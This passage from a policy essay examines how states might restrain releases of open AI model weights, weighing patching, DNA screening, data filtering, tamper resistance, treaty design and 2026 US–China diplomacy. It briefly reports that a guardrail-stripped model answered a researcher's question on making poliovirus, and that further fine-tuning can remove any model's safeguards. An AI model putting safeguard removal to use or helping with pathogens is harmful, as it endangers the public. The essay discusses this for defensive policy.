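Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into attacks. Landolt and colleagues' rough estimates imply that, when both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the last users are exposed for about 12 weeks on average. If a finished patch reached everyone in two weeks instead of nine, their exposure would fall to five weeks, with no change in who has the model.

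A state can speed up software patching with automatic updates, deadlines for hospitals and utilities, and money for people who maintain widely used free software. It can't easily help the owner of an old medical device whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

Complying states can guard against engineered diseases by having DNA orders screened. Someone who follows a model's instructions for building a virus still has to obtain its genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A state can require this of its own suppliers and ban imports from suppliers that don't do it.

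Screening DNA orders has gaps. An attacker may split an order among several companies, make the DNA on a laboratory machine, or alter a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat. An epidemic that begins in a country without screening can also spread to countries that have it. But there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can copy a file, and suppliers have to ship a physical product, so a nearly universal screening rule is probably easier to enforce than a nearly universal restraint on weights.

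### Safeguards the releaser has to build in

Some protections can stay with published weights, but only if the developer adds them before publication. For example, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems* finds that this works best when developers remove material from an entire scientific field. Several filtering experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

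Filtering training data has had mixed results. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to give less durable protection when it aims to make a model refuse requests or to remove a narrow scientific topic. Computer security is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it.

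MacCarthy describes a case in which filtering might have mattered. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct. But a model that had never learned the relevant biology would probably have given little help, with or without guardrails.

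Developers can also train a model to resist tampering. For example, they might simulate an attacker's attempts to restore a harmful ability and adjust the weights until those attempts work less well. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so such methods can at most make the work burdensome. This deters people who lack the skill or patience, but it helps much less if one person succeeds and publishes the altered version, because everyone else can then download it.

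Tamper resistance may be more valuable to honest users. Özcan and colleagues note that people can accidentally weaken a model's safety while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A company that fine-tunes a foreign model for its customers has good reason to want safeguards that survive the process.

A laboratory in a non-complying state will probably be more willing to filter out some kinds of dangerous knowledge than others. Few paying customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a commercial laboratory loses little by removing it. But removing the knowledge behind cyberattacks could make the model worse at programming, which is one of its main selling points. Complying states can make filtering cheaper by funding the research and sharing the tools, but they can't filter a model that someone has already published.

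### What can replace a universal restraint

Restricting access to a resource can substitute for a universal restraint only if attackers or developers need that resource and the complying states control nearly all of its sources. Advanced chips come closest to meeting both conditions. As long as training a dangerous model takes more computing power than a laboratory can get without those states' permission, they can constrain even developers that never agreed to a restraint. But they lose this power over a given capability as training becomes more efficient and China makes better chips.

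DNA screening could prevent some biological attacks even when the attacker has the model, if almost all suppliers took part. An installed software patch also protects its user no matter who has the model, but only from one flaw. Attackers will look for others, so patching has to keep pace with each new release. Fraud and fake sexual images have no comparable checkpoint, and someone can make such images at home with a small model and no special materials.

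Takedowns, duties on hosts and tamper resistance only partly make up for the lack of a universal restraint. A determined person can still get a usable copy, but these measures deter many casual misusers and slow some others. This helps considerably against fraud and routine hacking. To prevent a catastrophe that a single well-equipped group could cause, complying states still need the states that host the other capable developers to restrict releases too.

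## How agreements bring in hold-outs or survive them

No state can order another to restrain its developers, but an agreement can change what the other state gains by refusing. States have done this in other fields by delaying obligations until enough countries join, restricting trade with outsiders, paying countries that lose from the agreement, threatening to resume the forbidden activity, and checking each other's compliance. Each method suits some of the games between states described earlier better than others.

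### Changing what a hold-out gains

Many treaties bind nobody until a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Such a threshold helps in the severe-harm game, where a state that restrains while its rival releases gets −10 instead of −7 and so hesitates to restrain first. If no obligation starts until every capable state has joined, a state can sign early without risking the −10.

A clause that brings an agreement into force only if every capable state joins can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If one of two states refuses to join, both release and each gets −1, whereas joining gives each 0. But this works only if the hold-out believes that the other state would go back to releasing. If it expects the other to restrain anyway, it does better by staying out. The clause also gives every capable state a veto over the agreement.

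Trade measures work on states that prefer to stay outside. Suppose a restraining state in the prisoner's dilemma imposes a penalty of 2 on a state that releases, while a state that is releasing its own models penalises nobody. A state then faces these results:

| What the other state does | Result of restraining | Result of releasing, no penalty | Result of releasing, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
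| Restrains | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Releases | −2 | −1 | −1 |

With the penalty, releasing is no longer always the better choice, and each state does best by doing what the other does. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, which a minimum-participation clause can solve. Barrett has made this argument about the ozone treaty. But penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them, so a hold-out may doubt that those states will impose them.

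Payments suit a state that would lose by restraining even if every other state restrained. In the earlier example, a state gained 3 units by releasing and suffered 2 of the 100 units of harm. A payment of slightly more than 1 unit would persuade it to hold back, and the rest of the world would avoid 98 units of harm. Payments could also work in the mild-harm game, where two states prefer mutual release and ten other countries lose 20 units between them. Those ten could pay each of the two a little over 1 unit, on condition that both hold back. However, paying for restraint gives other states a reason to build models they can be paid not to release.

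Reciprocity works only when states face the decision repeatedly. Suppose two states in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice with each generation of models, and each permanently abandons restraint once the other has released a model's weights. A state that breaks the bargain gains 1 now and gets −1 in every later generation, while mutual restraint gives 0 throughout. If each generation matters d times as much to the state as the one before, it keeps the bargain when d/(1 − d) is greater than 1, or when d is above one half. For a government that expects the next model to decide the race, d may be lower than that.

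In the severe-harm game, the threat to answer one release with another doesn't deter anyone, because the state that released first already has a payoff of −7 and a second release doesn't change it. Retaliation has to take some other form, such as withholding chips.

Verification matters in the severe-harm game because a state with one rival does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 30%. Verification also determines how large a penalty has to be. If other states identify a violator only a quarter of the time, a penalty of 2 averages out to 0.5, and releasing is again the better choice. Everyone notices a public release, but other states may not see it coming, and they may not be able to prove who did it if the files were posted anonymously.

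### How the ozone treaty became universal

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 16, the treaty could take effect only once at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so eleven small countries could not have brought it into force.

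Article 4 required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined within a year of the treaty taking effect, and provided for a later ban on products containing the chemicals. A country that met the treaty's limits without joining could ask for an exemption, so the bans depended on what a country did, not whether it had signed. The bans were also credible because they protected the parties' own manufacturers from foreign competitors who could still use the cheaper chemicals.

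China and India stayed out at first, although the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. They planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade bans were starting to take effect in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In 2009 the Protocol and its parent convention became the first UN treaties that every member state had ratified.

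Some factories evaded the Montreal Protocol's ban anyway. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The next year Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, emissions soon fell again, and the treaty survived. The extra gas will stay in the air for decades, but it added little to what was already there.

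Not all of this would work for a treaty on weights. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the American government expected to benefit even if it acted alone. Customs officers can stop a tank of gas at a port but not a file, so a trade measure against a country that permits dangerous releases would have to target something else its developers need.

### Encryption and the cost of going alone

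In the early 1990s, the American government treated most encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily sell abroad only products with short keys, usually of 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations for eight days.

Foreign companies filled the gap left by American export controls on encryption. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, of which at least 167 used strong methods. President Clinton had already rejected the argument that foreign supply made the controls futile, in an executive order of November 1996. He held that American exports could harm national security even when comparable foreign products were available, and that courts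 couldn't examine the question of foreign availability without exposing secrets.

The controls were also awkward to apply to information. Anyone could send a printed book of encryption code abroad, but posting the same text online required a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of PGP, a program for encrypting email, and published a working version.

Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999, holding that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the court had ruled again. The new rules let people post source code on the internet if they told the government where it was, and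 let companies export retail encryption products of any strength after a review. The case added to the pressure but left no binding appellate ruling for the next developer to rely on.

The United States did try to extend the restraint to other countries. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys above 64 bits. But they exempted software in the public domain and left enforcement to each member. The agreement didn't penalize countries that stayed out or compensate those that lost from the restraint. More importantly, many governments and companies thought strong encryption did more good than harm, since online shopping and banking depended on it. They were in something like the mild-harm game, and American officials had nothing to offer that would make restraint worthwhile for them.

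The controls did delay strong encryption for ordinary users abroad, who got weakened versions of American browsers for years. Many servers still accepted the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this to break into supposedly secure connections. A proposed restraint on weights would probably face a similar fight if it covered models that most businesses want.

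### Why one violation did not end the norm on embryo editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. There was no worldwide treaty against this, but Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies banned the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it.

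Other scientists, including many who work on gene editing, condemned He Jiankui almost at once. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, from March 2021. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but the health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead.

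Punishment was only part of the reason. He Jiankui's experiment didn't make the next one much easier, because the editing method was already public and another scientist would still need embryos, a fertility clinic, trained staff and willing parents, all within reach of some country's police. The possible harm was also serious but limited to a few children and their descendants.

Since then the norm has come under commercial pressure. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, but by that autumn several American start-ups were working towards heritable editing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that one of them, Preventive, had looked at places where it could do the work legally, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed unless research showed the method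 to be safe. If a country did host such a clinic, it would be the first time someone broke the norm without any court punishing them, which would test the norm more severely than He Jiankui's violation did.

### What a violator gives to everyone else

The CFC factories and He Jiankui each did a limited amount of harm, and a government could stop them from doing more. A norm can survive violations like these, but not one that permanently supplies everybody, at least for the thing already released. PGP came close to this once volunteers had put it online, since no later prosecution could make strong encryption scarce again.

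Suppose a norm has a 10% chance of being violated each year, so that one violation is expected on average over ten years. If each violation does a bounded amount of harm, people suffer about one violation's worth. If a single violation gives everyone permanent access, there is a 65% chance that it will happen within the decade, and everyone will have to live with the result. Punishment then helps only by deterring the first violator. If a credible threat cut the yearly risk to 2%, the ten-year risk would fall to 18%.

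An open-weight release cannot be undone, but how much harm it adds depends on the capability. For fraud and fake sexual pictures, each new model adds a little to what existing ones can do. The harm builds up with each release, as it does with each tonne of CFCs, instead of coming mostly from the first, as it does when a secret leaks. A norm against release can therefore survive some violations.

Computer attacks are harder to classify. Once a model that can break into networks is public, attackers have it permanently, but it becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. The harm from a violation therefore fades if defenders act quickly.

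If a model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, a single release could be enough to make the restraint fail for that capability. Punishing the developer wouldn't take the instructions away from anyone, and other states would have to rely on DNA screening and similar barriers.

Publishing a model's weights would defeat the restraint only for what that model can do. Kimi K3's weights are permanently available, but K3 was far weaker at computer attacks than the leading closed models, so there was still reason to withhold those models after Moonshot released it. A restraint on weights has to hold separately at each level of capability, and a state that punishes one release can still deter the next. The danger is that governments will treat a release at one level as proof that the whole effort has failed.

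### What an agreement on weights would need

Such an agreement would have to include the United States and China from the start, because their companies build nearly all the most capable models. A clause like Article 16, based on capability instead of consumption, could bring the agreement into effect once it covered every developer whose best model was, say, less than a year behind the frontier. In late 2026, the two governments could probably meet that condition together. Each would know that the agreement depended on it, so neither could hope to benefit from the other's restraints without accepting its own.

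As training gets cheaper, more countries will have capable developers, and the agreement would need a way to bring those countries in. Having the main countries that supply chips and cloud computing as early members would help, even if they had no frontier laboratory, because they could refuse to supply a developer in a country that stayed out.

The two governments would also need a shared threshold. It would have to rely on tests of specific abilities, because training computation and model size are poor guides to danger. Engineered pathogens are the most promising subject for agreement. China has about a sixth of the world's people and the United States about a quarter of the world's economy, so each would suffer a large share of the harm from an epidemic. Both therefore have a reason to restrain releases, as long as each trusts the other. Agreeing on cyber capabilities would be harder,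 because both governments use them and neither wants to reveal how good its own are.

Tests go out of date quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds the countries that voted against it. The parties to an agreement on weights could update the tests in the same way. They should also be able to relax the threshold when defences improve, since many countries lose something while a useful model stays closed.

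Detection has to come before publication. An agreement could require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for a fixed period, longer than the few days foreign testers had with K3, before publishing its weights. Testers abroad could use the hosted model without holding a copy, while testers in the developer's own country would examine the weights with the safeguards removed. The developer could also register a hash of the tested file so that anyone could check whether the published file was the one that had passed.

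Each side would have to trust the other's domestic testers to some extent, even though those testers might protect a company their government favors. The two sides would also have to compare test results without exchanging instructions for weapons. A government could disguise a deliberate release as an anonymous leak, so the agreement would need to hold each state responsible for how well its laboratories guard their weights.

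The penalty has to reach the developer, and the developer's own government is best placed to impose it, as China did with He Jiankui. In the United States, the unresolved free-speech question could make a criminal penalty difficult. If the home state refuses to act, other states can cut the developer off from chips, rented computing and customers. This would hurt a company that wants to train another model, but would have little effect on one that has already achieved its aim or has a domestic supply of chips.

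Washington has already used much of this leverage for other purposes, so it can't threaten Chinese developers with restrictions on chips and remote computing that are already in force. It could offer to ease some of them in return for restraint in releasing weights. Many American officials would object that the extra chips would help China build more dangerous models, and they might be right if China then withheld the weights but used the models for its army.

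Countries that now rely on free models would want compensation too, and some of them are American allies. NTIA listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively support open models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, partly with government money. The equivalent of the Multilateral Fund might be cheap hosted access to the withheld models, help with running weaker open ones, and a promise not to cut anyone off without notice. Countries would need some convincing to believe that promise after the American directive of June 2026.

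### Where diplomacy stands

No diplomatic initiative of 2026 has produced a restraint on releasing weights, and two lean toward open release. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese project based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. Its stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists open-source collaboration among its purposes.

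WAICO's membership is large but includes few countries with capable developers other than China. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

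Most of these countries stand to gain from releases. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian diplomat at WAICO's first summit called for affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries and criticised technological restrictions. WAICO would be an unlikely place to negotiate a ban on publishing weights. But if China ever agreed to one, it could use WAICO to give members supervised access to models instead. Homeland Security Newswire says that an institution which can spread a resource can also ration it, and that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

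The United States and China both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). On 23 July, APEC's digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu and encouraged members to support open-source models that employ "strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). APEC's high-level AI forum used the same wording. The ministers didn't define this assurance or name anyone to check it, and they acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI policy.

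Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, reads the phrase as a way for hesitant governments to test and verify open models before using them, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The statement contains no request to withhold a model that fails a safety test, though a government could go beyond Sun's reading and argue that such a model doesn't deserve support. In the declaration from their November meeting in Shenzhen, APEC's leaders did no more on AI than praise efforts to advance discussions, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

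Direct talks between Washington and Beijing are more promising because those two governments could meet the participation condition on their own. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions the release of weights. The governments could use the incident channel to warn each other that a dangerous model is about to become public, but a report sent after publication would be too late to prevent the release.

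The US and China came closest to discussing restraints on releasing weights in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. "Release" here could mean opening a hosted service as well as publishing weights. Common tests would be a first step towards a common threshold, but exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to hold back a model that does badly.

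Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action by itself. The reported agreement concerns how armies use AI, regardless of who holds the weights. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how it would work.

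Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so he may want something looser than a treaty. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. For the guardrails to restrain releases, both governments would have to require tests before developers publish the weights of their strongest models, and refuse publication when a model fails. The two leaders have announced neither commitment.
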